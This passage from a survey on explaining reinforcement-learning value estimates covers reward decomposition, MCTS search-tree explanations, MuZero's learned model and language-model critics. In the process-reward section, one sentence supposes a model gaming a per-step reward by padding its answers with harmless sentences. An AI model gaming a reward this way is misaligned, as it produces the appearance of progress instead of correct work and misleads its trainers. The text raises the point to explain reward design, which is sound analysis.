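Other methods separate rewards by time instead of type. Ruggeri, Russo and Inam (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, predict the expected outcome at each future step. For s₃, the value of 9 would become the list 0, 10, which distinguishes it from an immediate reward of 9. A 50% chance of 20 would give the same list, though, because each entry is still an average. An engineer who knows that the only possible reward is 20 can infer the 50% chance from an average of 10. *Explaining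 An Agent's Future Beliefs Through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* reports that networks trained to play Atari games can learn to make such predictions with little further training and almost no loss of performance.

### Components for an existing controller

Engineers may not want to retrain a controller that already works. *CrystalBox* (Patel, Abdu Jyothi and Narodytska, 2024) leaves the controller unchanged and adds a second network that predicts the reward components.

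In one CrystalBox example, a controller chooses the quality of the next few seconds of a streamed video. Its reward combines picture quality, a penalty for changes in quality and a penalty for stalling. The controller chose medium quality in one situation and high quality in another, although the recent histories were similar. A standard method that ranks inputs by importance listed nearly the same inputs for both actions in both situations: recent download times, the sizes of the video segments and the amount of video in the buffer. CrystalBox predicted that high quality would cause stalling in the first situation but not in the second.

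To train the predictor, Patel and colleagues replay recorded network conditions in a simulator, let the controller act and add up the discounted rewards of each type. The predictor learns to match these sums. Some runs begin with an action the controller might not have chosen, so the predictor also learns about the alternatives. The predictor does not bootstrap, so it avoids the accumulated bias of TD learning.

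The researchers tested CrystalBox on recorded conditions they had held back. Its predictions were more accurate than estimates from simulating a sample of possible futures, and took less than 10 milliseconds, compared with 50 to 250 for the simulations. Training the predictor and controller together made one or the other worse, depending on how the researchers weighted the two goals.

The method suits tasks with informative rewards at every step. In chess or a maze, where the reward may come only at the end, the observed sums would vary much more and the predictor would need far more data.

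CrystalBox explains the consequences of an action, not the controller's internal calculation. If the controller's value estimate were badly wrong, CrystalBox could correctly predict a poor outcome without showing why the controller chose the action. An engineer could test for such an error by comparing the sum of CrystalBox's predicted components with the controller's own estimate, if it has one. A large gap would mean at least one of them was wrong.

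### Maps of expected future states

Yau and colleagues wanted to recover the future behind the estimate itself, including its mistakes. Alongside each action value, their method stores a map, M(s, a), of the expected discounted number of visits to every combination of state and action. Whenever Q-learning updates an action value, the method updates the map in the same way:

M(s, a) ← M(s, a) + α[1(s, a) + γM(s′, a*) − M(s, a)]

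The term 1(s, a) counts the current visit, and a* is the action with the highest value in the next state. Multiplying each expected visit by its reward and adding the results gives back the action value.

At s₃, the map contains one visit to s₃, which has no reward, and 0.9 visits to s₄, which has a reward of 10, so the total is 9. If s₃ instead led with equal probability to one of two states, with rewards of 20 and 0, the map would contain 0.45 visits to each. The total would still be 0.45 × 20 = 9, but the map would be different.

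If the map and the action values both start at zero, they agree after every update, even while the values are still wrong. For example, one program learned a simplified game of blackjack from a small, fixed set of recorded hands. Its map overestimated the risk of going over 21 after taking another card, which explained why the program stopped too early. Simulating its policy would have shown the early stop but not the overestimated risk.

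In another test, a simulated taxi had to collect a passenger. Going east had a value of 7.71 and going south 7.08, and the maps showed that the two actions led to different routes of similar quality. Later, the best action had a value of −2.37 and the second best −5.20, and the maps showed that the second-best action would leave the taxi stuck where it was.

This method needs a lot of memory. With 1,000 combinations of state and action, it needs 1,000 maps of 1,000 entries each. A network can approximate the maps, but it starts from random weights, so the guarantee of agreement no longer holds. Discounting also hides some of the timing. An entry of 0.81 could mean a 100% chance of a visit two steps later or a 90% chance one step later.

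For larger problems, Yau and colleagues suggest replacing individual states with concepts that people know. A chess program could then explain a move by predicting that it will lead to a pinned knight.

### Values computed from chosen predictions

Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, developed a method along these lines. People choose a list of features, such as a spacecraft's speed or the damage to a base in a strategy game. One network predicts the discounted future total of each feature, F₁ to F_n, and a second network, C, turns the predictions into an action value:

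Q(s, a) = C(F₁(s, a), …, F_n(s, a))

Since the action value depends only on these predictions, they cannot be a story added afterwards. But C need not be a weighted sum, so the method has to decide how much each prediction contributed. It moves in a straight line from the predictions for the rejected action b to those for the chosen action a, and calculates the average slope of C for each feature along the way. With θᵢ as that average slope,

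Q(s, a) − Q(s, b) = Σᵢ θᵢ [Fᵢ(s, a) − Fᵢ(s, b)]

Suppose the value is the chance that a load arrives multiplied by its size. The chosen action has a 0.9 chance of delivering 20 units, so its value is 18. The rejected action has a 0.5 chance of delivering 10 units, so its value is 5. Along the straight line between them, the load averages 15 units and the chance averages 0.7. The better chance contributes 15 × 0.4 = 6 to the difference in value and the larger load contributes 0.7 × 10 = 7, for a total of 13.

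That division is partly a convention. If we improved the chance first and then the load, the contributions would be 4 and 9. In the opposite order, they would be 8 and 5. All three versions add up to 13, so a user should not give much weight to small differences between the contributions.

The extra structure did not noticeably harm performance. On a pole-balancing task and the lunar lander, the method did as well as ordinary DQN. In Tug of War, a strategy game built on StarCraft II, a version with 17 features beat the opponent it had trained against in nearly all of its games.

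The explanations revealed gaps in what the systems had learned. In the pole-balancing task, a cart near the right edge of its track correctly moved left. When the researchers mirrored the situation, the cart moved left again, towards the nearer edge. The main contribution came from keeping the pole upright, which suggested that the system had not learned how dangerous the left edge was. In Tug of War, the system lost to an unfamiliar opponent because it saved its money for an attack in the top lane while its base in the bottom lane was threatened. It had probably never lost that way in training.

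### How far the components explain

Each component is also a learned value, so it has the same problems. Its estimates can accumulate bias, and missing data can leave them wrong even when the training error is zero. Errors in different components can also cancel. If the correct components of a value are 6 and 3, estimates of 16 and −7 give the right total but a badly misleading explanation. Checking the total against observed returns would not reveal these errors, so engineers have to check each component separately. Lin, Lam and Fern did this by running their policies many times, and found that the prediction errors were small by the end of training.

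Comparisons are also difficult because they require an accurate value for the rejected action. A good system rarely takes that action, so its data may contain few examples of what happens after it. Random exploration adds some examples, but it can distort the components if they describe the exploring policy instead of the finished one.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) describes a case of this in a strategy game built for a user study. During training, the system sometimes attacked its own side at random. The finished system appeared to attack its own side only when it had no other target, but its components still predicted heavy penalties for damage to friendly units, even for many attacks on enemies. The bars on the screen accurately displayed the learned values, but those values reflected the random attacks made during training,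 which had stopped.

When a system has only one source of reward, reward decomposition returns the original value. AlphaZero, for example, is rewarded only for the result of the game. The value can still be split by predicted features, but someone has to choose the features, and they may leave out ones that matter. At the junction, a component called "payoff" with a value of 9 would not show whether the network was responding to the distance to the payoff or to the colour of the corridor. Finding out why a network predicts a component's value still requires probes or experiments on the network.

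Accurate predictions may also have little to do with a system's decisions. In *Interpretable by Design*, Zakershahrak (2025) trained networks to answer questions about small grid worlds, such as which cells were within reach. One measure of accuracy was the overlap between the predicted and correct sets of cells, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Training | Overlap for reachable cells | Return from acting |
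|---|---|---|
| Questions only | 0.99 | 0.31 |
| Acting only | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.82 |

The network that gave the best answers performed worst when acting, so a separate output that answers questions well is weak evidence about what drives the choice of action. Lin, Lam and Fern's design avoids this problem by forcing the value to depend on the predictions, but it doesn't reveal why the second network weights them as it does.

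### What people learn from the explanations

Anderson and colleagues tested reward components on 124 people with no background in AI. Participants watched the system make 14 decisions in the strategy game. Some saw a bar for each reward component, some saw saliency maps, some saw both and some saw neither. Afterwards, all the participants described how the system worked.

People who saw the bars gave better descriptions than those who did not. But of the three groups with explanations, only the one that saw both kinds did significantly better than the group that saw neither. Only eight people noticed that the agent gave too much weight to the risk of hitting friendly units, and all eight had seen the bars.

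The explanations did not consistently help people predict the system's next action. On three of the 14 decisions, the group with both explanations predicted worst and the group with none predicted best. Some participants said the amount of information confused them. The group with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023) combined reward bars with short videos. Each video showed what a simulated car did and what would have happened if it had taken its second-best action and then followed its usual policy for seven steps. Participants had to work out which rewards, such as those for driving fast or changing lanes, had more influence on each car's behavior.

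| Explanation | Correct answers, first study (115 people) | Correct answers, second study (49 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Selected scenes only | 31% | Not tested |
| Videos of the alternative | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| Videos and reward bars | 64% | 63% |

The bars show which rewards the system predicts, and the videos show the events that produce them, so it makes sense that they work better together. Yet 53% of participants in the second study ranked the combination last, and 57% ranked the videos alone first. A developer who relied on these rankings would have chosen a less informative explanation.

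Comparisons are not always the best form of explanation either. In *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022) tested full descriptions of a policy against descriptions of only how it differed from one the participants already knew. The full descriptions generally worked better when they were the same length or shorter, and no worse when they were longer. Remembering the familiar policy takes effort, which may cancel the benefit of a shorter description. The result may not apply to a choice between two actions that a user can see side by side.

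### Readable value functions and their cost

All these methods keep a neural network as the value function. The alternative is a value function that people can read directly, like Shannon's chess formula. The history of Stockfish shows how much weaker this can make a chess engine.

Until 2020, Stockfish evaluated positions with a formula that experts had built from chess concepts and tuned over many test games. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, the neural network added that August takes basic inputs and was trained on evaluations that moderately deep searches gave for millions of positions. The network was slower to compute, and Copeland reported in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* that Stockfish examined about half as many positions per second with it.

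The network version was still stronger. The Chessprogramming wiki puts its initial advantage at 80 Elo points or more. Elo ratings measure playing strength, and a player who is d points ahead can expect an average score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. An advantage of 80 points corresponds to a score of 61%. By the time the developers removed the hand-written formula in August 2023, it was about 250 points weaker, according to Lichess' *SF wiki exploration*, which quotes the program's documentation. That corresponds to a score of 81% for the network. Some of the later gap may reflect three more years of work on the network, so it is not a pure measure of the cost of readability.

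Researchers can also train a network first and then fit a simpler model to it. *Toward Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Linear Model U-Trees* (2018) fits a decision tree to the action values of a DQN. Each branch tests one feature, such as whether a car's speed is above some threshold, and each leaf calculates the value as a weighted sum of the features. The table compares the average scores of the network and the best tree when they played the same games. Higher scores are better.

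| Task | Network | Tree | Leaves in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a car up a hill | −126.4 | −149.9 | 453 |
| Balancing a pole | 175.5 | 147.9 | 416 |
| Flappy Bird | 123.4 | 103.3 | 229 |

A person can follow one path through such a tree. In the hill task, one rule covers a car that has almost stopped on the left-hand slope and gives the highest value to pushing right. But few people could keep hundreds of leaves in mind, so the tree explains individual values better than it explains the whole function.

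Trees that fitted the network's values closely did not always play well. On the hill task, another kind of tree had an average error of 0.27 but scored −200, the worst result in the comparison. The best-playing tree trained on the same data had a larger average error, 0.47, but scored −154.6. The training data included many poor actions from early in the network's training, and a tree that fitted all of it equally well could still be wrong at the few moments that decided the game.

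Trees that copy a policy instead of a value function similarly lose performance on harder tasks. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) allowed trees with up to 1,024 leaves. They nearly matched the original networks on several simple tasks, and one did better than its network at landing a spacecraft. But on two simulated running and walking robots, the trees scored 5,023 against the network's 8,898 on one and 1,815 against 3,917 on the other.

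A critic can help decide where a simple copy of a policy needs more detail. Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2026), in *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models*, divide the possible states into regions and use a linear formula for the action in each. The method adds another region wherever the critic gives the copied policy too low a value. This puts the detail where mistakes matter, provided the critic locates them correctly. They report that a reasonably small set of formulas comes close to the original policy, but they still describe balancing performance and readability as difficult.

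A formula can sometimes be much shorter than a tree. *Symbolic Regression Methods for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) searches for a mathematical expression that satisfies the Bellman equation, either directly or through repeated updates. On the right-hand path at the junction, a suitable expression would be

V(s_k) = 10 × 0.9^(4−k)

This gives all five values exactly and shows that they depend on the distance to the reward. In Dong and colleagues' world of shifting binary digits, a rule that reads one digit could likewise replace an enormous tree. Such a search can find a short rule only if one exists and the designer has included the operations needed to express it.

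## Explaining a planner's choice and where the explanation stops

A readable formula shows how the value of a state arises. A planner with an unreadable value function can still provide a record of the futures it simulated before it chose an action. A network that maps a state directly to an action leaves no such record. A person can use the planner's record to ask why it chose one action, why it rejected another, and what it would do if events went differently.

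### Questions a search tree can answer

Baier and Kaisers (2020), in *Explainable Search*, proposed a research programme on explaining a planner's decisions from its search tree. They argue that the tree itself needs explaining, because it can hold thousands of simulated states and even the people who wrote the search struggle to read it. Most earlier work had focused on explaining the neural network. In one of their examples, a rescue robot reports only that going left gives an 11% higher chance of clearing the first floor in time. Its supervisor would also want to know what could happen next and which outcomes the robot had compared.

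An explanation should be a conversation, since one answer usually prompts another question. Users should also be able to give the planner information, because a grandmaster or a rescue supervisor may know something it lacks. The planner should store a record of what its user already understands and use it in later conversations. It could also favour plans that people will find easy to follow.

The fifth part is to explain futures that the search skipped. Suppose a student asks why a chess tutor did not capture the queen. If the search never tried the capture because it looked too bad, the search tree does not contain the answer, so the tutor has to run a new search to show what would go wrong. The sixth part is to explain the search together with the neural networks that evaluate the leaves of its tree.

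Their follow-up, *Towards Explainable MCTS* (2020), describes working commands for two board games, Connect Four and Breakthrough. "Why not" compares the recommended move with one the user names. It shows the likely continuation of each and how often the simulations reached outcomes that players care about, such as the loss of a particular piece. "Explore" lets the user step through the search tree, and "think about" makes the program run more simulations of a neglected move and report whether its recommendation changes. With "search together", the program pauses its search at an important position to ask what the user would expect there. Baier and Kaisers had not yet tested the commands on users. They also note that a user who explores down to the leaves will find few simulations and very uncertain estimates there.

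Large trees also need shortening. *Structure and Reduction of MCTS for Explainable-AI* (2024) uses information theory to simplify the trees of AlphaZero-type planners, and some of the quantities this requires can be calculated during the search.

### Checking the tree against a dispatcher's requirements

*Enabling MCTS Explainability for Sequential Planning Through Computation Tree Logic* (An, Baier and colleagues, 2024) describes an explainer for a planner that assigns passengers to buses. The explainer is intended for dispatchers, who know the routes but not the algorithm.

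The explainer turns each question into a logical formula and checks it against the tree. To find out whether a passenger will be picked up on time, it uses

AG (estimated pick-up time ≤ requested time + allowed delay)

Here AG means "in every later state on every path". A single late pick-up anywhere in the tree makes the formula false, so the explainer also counts how often the condition fails and by how much. One sample answer is for a passenger who wants to arrive by 5:33 pm. In about 150 simulated futures, the proposed bus was late about 10% of the time, by 19 to 27 minutes, mainly because it had to make four other stops first.

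If a dispatcher asks why another bus did not get the job, the explainer first checks whether that bus would break a fixed rule, such as its capacity limit, and then whether it would be slower than the chosen one. If the search had barely explored that option, the explainer extends the search tree from there before answering.

The researchers showed 82 people five routing decisions, each with three kinds of explanation: a map, a drawing of the search tree and the written answers. Participants rated the written answers highest for understandability, satisfaction, completeness and help in judging the planner's reliability. The advantage was larger among people who knew nothing about MCTS. But about 60% of the participants had at least a basic knowledge of MCTS, which dispatchers generally lack. The ratings also measure what people thought of the explanations rather than what they learned from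 them, and the study of simulated cars found a difference between these.

These answers draw on events in the simulated futures, so a dispatcher can dispute them. For example, a dispatcher who knows that two of the four stops have been cancelled can see that the expected delay is too long. A later version, *Combining LLMs with Logic-Based Framework to Explain MCTS* (An, Chen and colleagues, 2025), uses a language model to translate freely worded questions into logic but still takes its evidence from the search tree.

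### Reasons that come from the search method

An's formulas contain knowledge about buses, but Kowalski, Winands and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements*, looked for explanations that need no knowledge of the task. They worked with Ludii, which contains more than 1,400 games, many of which have no experts to consult. Programmers often make MCTS play better by having it record extra information, and the researchers turned this information into sentences explaining its moves.

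One addition to the search stores the worst and best results still possible from each position. When both are a win, the search has proved that the player can force a win. In a game of Breakthrough, 23 moves were available and one led to a proven win within two turns. That move's average score was only 0.46 on a scale from −1 to 1, because the average included simulations in which somebody played badly. The proof is a much better reason for choosing the move than the average is, because anyone can check it by following every reply to the end of the game.

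Other additions record how a move performs in general. In another Breakthrough position, three moves had better averages than the chosen one across all the positions where the simulations tried them. But the chosen move had by far the best record as a reply to the opponent's last move, which is something a player could learn from.

Some of the explanations describe only the algorithm. In Gomoku, where players try to get five stones in a row, the program chose a move with an estimated 55% chance of winning, although 95 other moves had higher estimates, including one at 100%. The explanation attributes the choice to a slightly better score on a second statistic, which averages all simulations that included the move at any point. This is accurate, but a player would probably want to know why the program did not choose an apparently certain win. The 100% estimate probably came from very few simulations,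 which the explanation does not mention. Kowalski and colleagues present the system as a proof of concept and did not test it on users.

### "Because its value was highest"

Experts have to write logical formulas and sentence templates, and a new task may need new ones. *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a language model, Llama 3.3, to answer questions directly from the recorded tree. The model first identifies which state and action a question is about. A separate step checks whether the tree contains enough simulations to answer it and, if not, requests more. The model then writes the answer.

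The researchers tested the system on 21 questions about FrozenLake, a small game in which an agent crosses slippery ice to reach a goal without falling into a hole. The model identified the right state for 20 questions but the right action for only 15. They then checked whether each answer mentioned the agent's choice, the risk and the action that the user had asked about. Fifteen answers passed every check, but an answer could pass even if what it said about these items was wrong.

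In the example printed in full, the user asks why the agent chose Left in state 6. According to the answer, Left had the highest average value, −0.733, compared with −0.789 for Down and −0.761 for Right. But the planner prefers actions with high average values, so this explanation would fit almost any choice it made, whatever the reason. The system also accepts values from either simulated games or a trained network, and the answer would read the same for both.

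According to the answer, the agent also rejected Down because of its high risk, 34.1%. In the data printed below that statement, Down has a risk of 78.4% and Left has 58.4%. If 34.1% were correct, Down would be much safer than Left, and its risk would be a reason to choose it.

The rules of the game help settle which figure is right. On the standard 4 × 4 map, state 6 lies between two holes. The agent moves in its chosen direction a third of the time and otherwise slides to either side with equal probability.

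| Action in state 6 | Chance of falling in at once | Risk in the answer's data |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 1/3 | 58.4% |
| Right | 1/3 | 60.0% |
| Down | 2/3 | 78.4% |
| Up | 2/3 | Not given |

If the test used this map, Down cannot have a risk of 34.1%, but 78.4% is plausible because that figure can include later falls. Left and Right are also equally good, since each has a one-in-three chance of ending in a hole and otherwise leads to the same two squares. The difference between −0.733 and −0.761 would then come only from how the search sampled them.

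A better answer would be that the agent headed for a hole because it would fall in only one time in three, whereas going up or down could have landed it in either hole, and that Right would have been just as good. The explanation stopped at the average value, although the rules of the game and the simulated moves contained all the information needed for this answer.

### Two steps and then a number

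In other cases, there is nothing more to report. Suppose a delivery robot can go through a corridor or a courtyard, and each minute adds an undiscounted penalty of 1. Its planner simulates two steps along each route and then uses a leaf value.

| Route | Two simulated steps | Leaf value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | −1 − 1 = −2 | −8 | −10 |
| Courtyard | −1 − 3 = −4 | −4 | −8 |

The robot takes the courtyard route, which is two minutes slower than the corridor in the simulated steps but is estimated to save four minutes afterwards. The user asks why the corridor's leaf value is so low.

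If the planner obtained that value by simulation, it can replay what happened. Suppose it ran ten continuations from the end of the corridor. In six, the lift worked and the robot needed 4 more minutes; in the other four, the lift was out of order and the robot needed 14. The average is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 14 = 8 minutes. If the user replies that someone repaired the lift this morning, the leaf value becomes −4 and the corridor's score −6, so the robot should change its route.

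Now suppose a neural network supplied the same leaf values. The scores, the choice and the explanation of the first two steps would stay the same. But the network calculates −8 directly from the state at the end of the corridor, without simulating a lift, a delay or any other event. The number may reflect lift failures in the training data, crowds at that time of day, or an error that bootstrapping carried over from another state. The user has no particular event to dispute, so the explanation ends at −8.

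Simulating further from that leaf would provide new evidence about whether −8 is reasonable, but it would not show why the network produced that value. Unless the new simulation reached the end of the task, it would also stop at another leaf value.

The futures that a planner can replay may be unrealistic. Many planners choose random actions in them, so the average may be based on a robot that wanders around the building. The user can at least see the wandering and discount the result.

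A planner can give some information about a network's leaf value without examining the network's internals. It can report that it would have chosen the corridor if that leaf value had been above −6. If the designer trained separate values for different rewards, the planner can also divide the −8 into a part for each reward.

Other methods describe a position in words. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) builds training examples by combining lines of play with descriptions of up to three features from a hand-written evaluation formula. It also includes tempting mistakes so that the explanations show why those moves fail. But Stockfish's neural network scores the positions, and the features in the text need not be the ones that affected its score. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) looks for concepts that are more common in winning positions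 than in losing ones. These concepts may be good reasons to prefer a position, whether or not the network used them.

### What experts found in a readable tree

*Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations* (Lam, Lin and colleagues, 2021) tested how much people can learn from a tree with network values at its leaves. The planner played Tug of War, a strategy game based on StarCraft. It used a learned model to simulate two decisions ahead, or one minute of play, so its tree could have up to 20 × 10 × 5 × 3 = 3,000 leaves. People could read every simulated state because it showed the numbers of troops and buildings and the health of each base.

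Five of the system's developers and designers spent about four hours on games that the planner had lost. They found several errors in the model by comparing its predictions with the rules. For instance, it predicted that a damaged base would regain health, which is impossible in this game. A script then found the same error just before the defeat in four of six lost games. The model also predicted enemy troops that the opponent had no building to produce.

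The leaf values were harder to check, because no rule of the game specifies what a position is worth. The team found one fault by comparing two nearly identical leaves. The network predicted a win by destroying the top base from one and the bottom base from the other. This showed that at least one estimate was probably wrong, but not which one or why. In another case, the planner continued simulating after its own base had fallen, and the network still predicted some chance of winning.

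The method depended on states that people could read. Lam and colleagues warn that this advantage disappears when a planner searches through learned internal states with no fixed meaning.

### Simulated steps that nobody can see

MuZero plans with a learned model that turns the current board or screen into a list of numbers, called a *hidden state*, and predicts how each action would change those numbers. The model is trained only to predict the reward, the value and the move probabilities. Schrittwieser and colleagues point out that a hidden state doesn't have to contain enough information to redraw the board.

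This design is based on *value equivalence*, which means that a sequence of actions earns the same total reward in the model as in the real world. At the junction, such a model could represent a red corridor and a blue one by the same hidden state if they led to the same rewards. This saves effort because the model can ignore whatever does not affect the decision. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) points out that success at control shows that a hidden state contains what the planner needs, but not that a person can understand it.

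A person can set up each of AlphaZero's simulated positions on a board, and only the leaf values are hard to interpret, whereas MuZero's simulated steps are hard to interpret as well.

Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, trained versions of MuZero with a decoder, an extra network that turns hidden states back into pictures. They used small-board Go, Gomoku and three Atari games. In the board games, the decoded pictures were accurate for the first few simulated steps and blurred by the twentieth. The Atari pictures were worse. The ball in Breakout was missing even before the simulation began, and small moving objects in the other games blurred or disappeared. During training, the researchers had compared the model's predictions with real play only up to five steps ahead.

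The decoder also showed which states the search had explored. In one Gomoku tree, some branches placed a stone on an occupied point, and others continued after a player had already won. The pictures of these impossible states were blurred, but the values often remained useful and still matched the game's result for about ten steps past its end.

This helps explain how MuZero can play well with an inaccurate model. In Go, the errors in the values went in both directions, so the average over many steps was much more accurate than a single value. In Pong, the errors tended to go in the same direction, so averaging did not help, but they stayed within a limited range. Larger searches improved play in both board games, but in Breakout and Ms. Pacman, performance fell once the search reached thousands of simulations.

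Adding the decoder did not consistently make MuZero stronger or weaker, so making its hidden states readable may have little effect on how well it plays. But Guei and colleagues trained the decoder together with the model, which favored hidden states that retain information about the picture, and those of an ordinary MuZero may retain less.

In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and Oliehoek (2024) measured how well MuZero's learned model predicts total rewards. They trained 30 systems on pole balancing, 30 on a lunar lander and ten on Breakout. Predictions for the next step or two were almost exact. Errors grew steadily over the five or ten steps that training had covered, even when the model predicted the results of MuZero's own behaviour. The models were therefore not fully value-equivalent.

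The errors were larger for action sequences that MuZero was unlikely to take. The researchers also ran the planner's search without guidance from its policy network and without learned leaf values, so that the result depended on the model. This failed completely in lunar lander and Breakout and worked only partly in pole balancing. They conclude that the policy network both saves time and keeps the search among actions for which the model's predictions are fairly accurate.

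This creates a problem for "why not" questions, which usually concern an action the planner would not have taken. An's explainer answers them by simulating the rejected action further, which works if the simulator is reliable. A MuZero explainer that did the same would rely on MuZero's model where that model is least accurate. It might report that the rejected action leads to disaster when the model has simply mispredicted the outcome.

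### A planner whose estimates people can correct

A designer can also choose what the network estimates, so that the explanation stops at something people can discuss. Stein (2021) did this in *Generating High-Quality Explanations for Navigation in Partially-Revealed Environments* for a robot that must reach a goal in a partly seen building. According to Stein, saying that the robot chose an action because it expected a lower cost is obvious but unhelpful.

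The robot's options are the openings that lead into unseen space. For each one, a network looks at a camera image and estimates three quantities:

- P, the probability that the opening leads to the goal
- S, the expected further cost if it does
- E, the expected cost of exploring it and turning back if it does not

The expected cost of trying an opening is then

Q = D + P × S + (1 − P) × (E + cost of the best remaining option)

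where D is the known cost of getting there. This is a form of the Bellman equation in which each step is a decision that a person might describe, such as trying the hallway on the left.

Suppose opening A costs 5 to reach, with P = 0.8, S = 20 and E = 10. Opening B costs 10 to reach from the start and 15 from A, and it certainly leads to the goal at a further cost of 30. Going to B first costs 10 + 30 = 40. Going to A first has an expected cost of 5 + 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × (10 + 15 + 30) = 32, so the robot tries A. It would choose B if the probability for A were below about 0.57. A user who knows that A leads to a row of closed offices can object that 0.8 is far too high.

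Stein's system finds such explanations by adjusting the network's weights until the robot prefers the action the user suggested. It then reports how the most important estimates, usually four, changed. If the user accepts the explanation, the robot keeps the new weights. The estimates it doesn't report may also change, because they depend on the same weights.

Stein tested these corrections on the 50 trials in which the learned planner had done worst compared with a simple planner that treats all unseen space as empty. A program with access to the whole map took the place of the user and corrected one decision in each trial.

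| Planner | Average distance travelled | Successful corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, no correction | 124.2 | – |
| Corrected through four estimates | 93.8 | 37 of 50 |
| Corrected through all estimates | 92.8 | 43 of 50 |
| Simple planner | 85.1 | – |

One correction removed most of the excess distance, although the simple planner still did better on these trials. Over 1,000 trials in the same kind of building, the learned planner travelled 9.1% less than the simple one even without corrections, so readable estimates did not prevent good performance. No people took part, so the experiment does not show whether users would spot the wrong estimates themselves.

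The explanation still ends at a network's output, so it does not show what in the image led the network to estimate 0.8. The estimates may also not be accurate probabilities. Stein notes that good performance can require artificially high probabilities to keep the robot from overlooking a possible route. A user who took 0.8 to mean eight times out of ten would then be misled.

### People also stop at judgement

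One reply is that people's explanations end in the same way. Baier and Kaisers compare the search to slow, deliberate thought and the network to fast, automatic judgement, two modes that psychologists distinguish in people. A grandmaster may calculate four moves ahead, say that White is clearly better in the final position, and stop. Most listeners would still think the grandmaster had explained something.

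An explanation has to stop somewhere, but a grandmaster can usually give some reasons for a judgement, such as that the black king is exposed or that a pawn is about to fall. These reasons may not be what produced the judgement, since people can be wrong about the sources of their intuitions. They are still useful because another player can look at the board and disagree. That player has much less to examine when a planner reports only a value of 0.6.

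A stopping point is therefore most useful when it predicts something people can observe and the decision depends on that prediction. The user also needs to know how often such predictions have been right in similar situations, and how wrong this one would have to be to change the choice. A proven win in Breakthrough easily meets these conditions. Stein's probabilities can meet them if someone records how often openings rated 0.8 lead to the goal. A MuZero hidden state without a decoder fails even the first condition, because it gives people no prediction they can check against the world.

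A chess or Go program's value predicts the result of the game, which can be observed, so its average accuracy is easy to measure. A user also needs to know how accurate the value is in positions similar to the current one, which is harder to establish. A user who knew only KataGo's average record would have trusted its wrong estimates during the cyclic attack.

Baier and Kaisers suggest that a planner could point out surprises, which are states that the network first rated as poor but deeper search found to be good, or the reverse. Over time, these would show users which kinds of position the network misjudges. But the method detects an error only if the search goes deep enough to correct it, and against the cyclic attack, KataGo's search often corrected the network too late.

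## Value estimates in language-model reasoning

Most value estimates for language models come from networks that output only a number, which estimates how likely an unfinished answer is to turn out correct. A language model can write a reason next to a number, which might explain more than a value network can.

### What an unfinished answer is worth

A language model writes one *token* at a time, usually a word or part of a word. The state is the question plus every token written so far, and the action is the next token. Each action adds its token to the text, so a planner can predict the next state exactly. On mathematics problems, the reward is usually 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, without discounting. The value of an unfinished answer is therefore the probability that the model will finish it correctly.

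Like any value, this probability depends on the policy, which here is the model that continues the text.

Suppose we stop a model after each step of a solution and let it finish the answer 100 times.

| Latest step | Is the step correct? | Successful continuations | Value | Change in value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, only the question | – | 60 of 100 | 0.6 | – |
| Restates the problem | Yes | 60 of 100 | 0.6 | 0 |
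| Starts a valid but very long calculation | Yes | 30 of 100 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| Switches to a shorter method | Yes | 90 of 100 | 0.9 | +0.6 |
| Copies a number wrongly | No | 70 of 100 | 0.7 | −0.2 |
| Corrects the number and gives the right answer | Yes | – | 1 | +0.3 |

The long calculation is valid but halves the chance of success. The copying error does less damage, because this model usually corrects it later.

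### Critics, process rewards and search

A critic estimates these values during training. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard training method, uses them to estimate which parts of an answer helped. In the simplest version, a token's credit, or *advantage*, is the value after the token minus the value before it. PPO makes tokens with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, and it limits the size of each change. The values shift as the language model improves, so the critic has to keep learning. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) contrasts this with a reward model, which scores answers by a fixed standard.

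A *process reward model* scores individual steps. If people labelled its training examples as correct or incorrect, it will score the long calculation in the table as correct and the copying error as incorrect. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* that such feedback does not directly estimate the current model's expected return. Some developers instead label a step by sampling continuations from it and counting how many succeed. A process reward model trained on those labels does estimate a value, but for the model that generated the continuations, which may not be the current one.

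A process reward can also estimate the change in value. The changes in the table add up to 0.4, the difference between the final value of 1 and the starting value of 0.6. If a designer rewarded the value at every step instead, a model could collect 0.9 repeatedly by adding harmless sentences.

A value model can also guide a search when the trained system answers a question. The system writes several possible next steps and continues from the one with the highest estimated value.

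### One result for thousands of tokens

The critic has to learn from a single result at the end of an answer that may run to thousands of tokens. PPO usually calculates each advantage by averaging several estimates, each of which uses recorded rewards for a different number of tokens and then the critic's value. A setting between 0 and 1, called λ (lambda), controls how much weight goes to the estimates that use recorded rewards for longer. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025) calculate in *VAPO* that with the common setting of 0.95, a reward 100 tokens away has a weight of only about 0.006. The advantage then depends almost entirely on the critic's own estimates, so bias from bootstrapping can build up.

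The critic may also have a poor starting point. Developers often initialize it with a copy of the reward model, which has learned to score finished answers and tends to give unfinished ones low scores.

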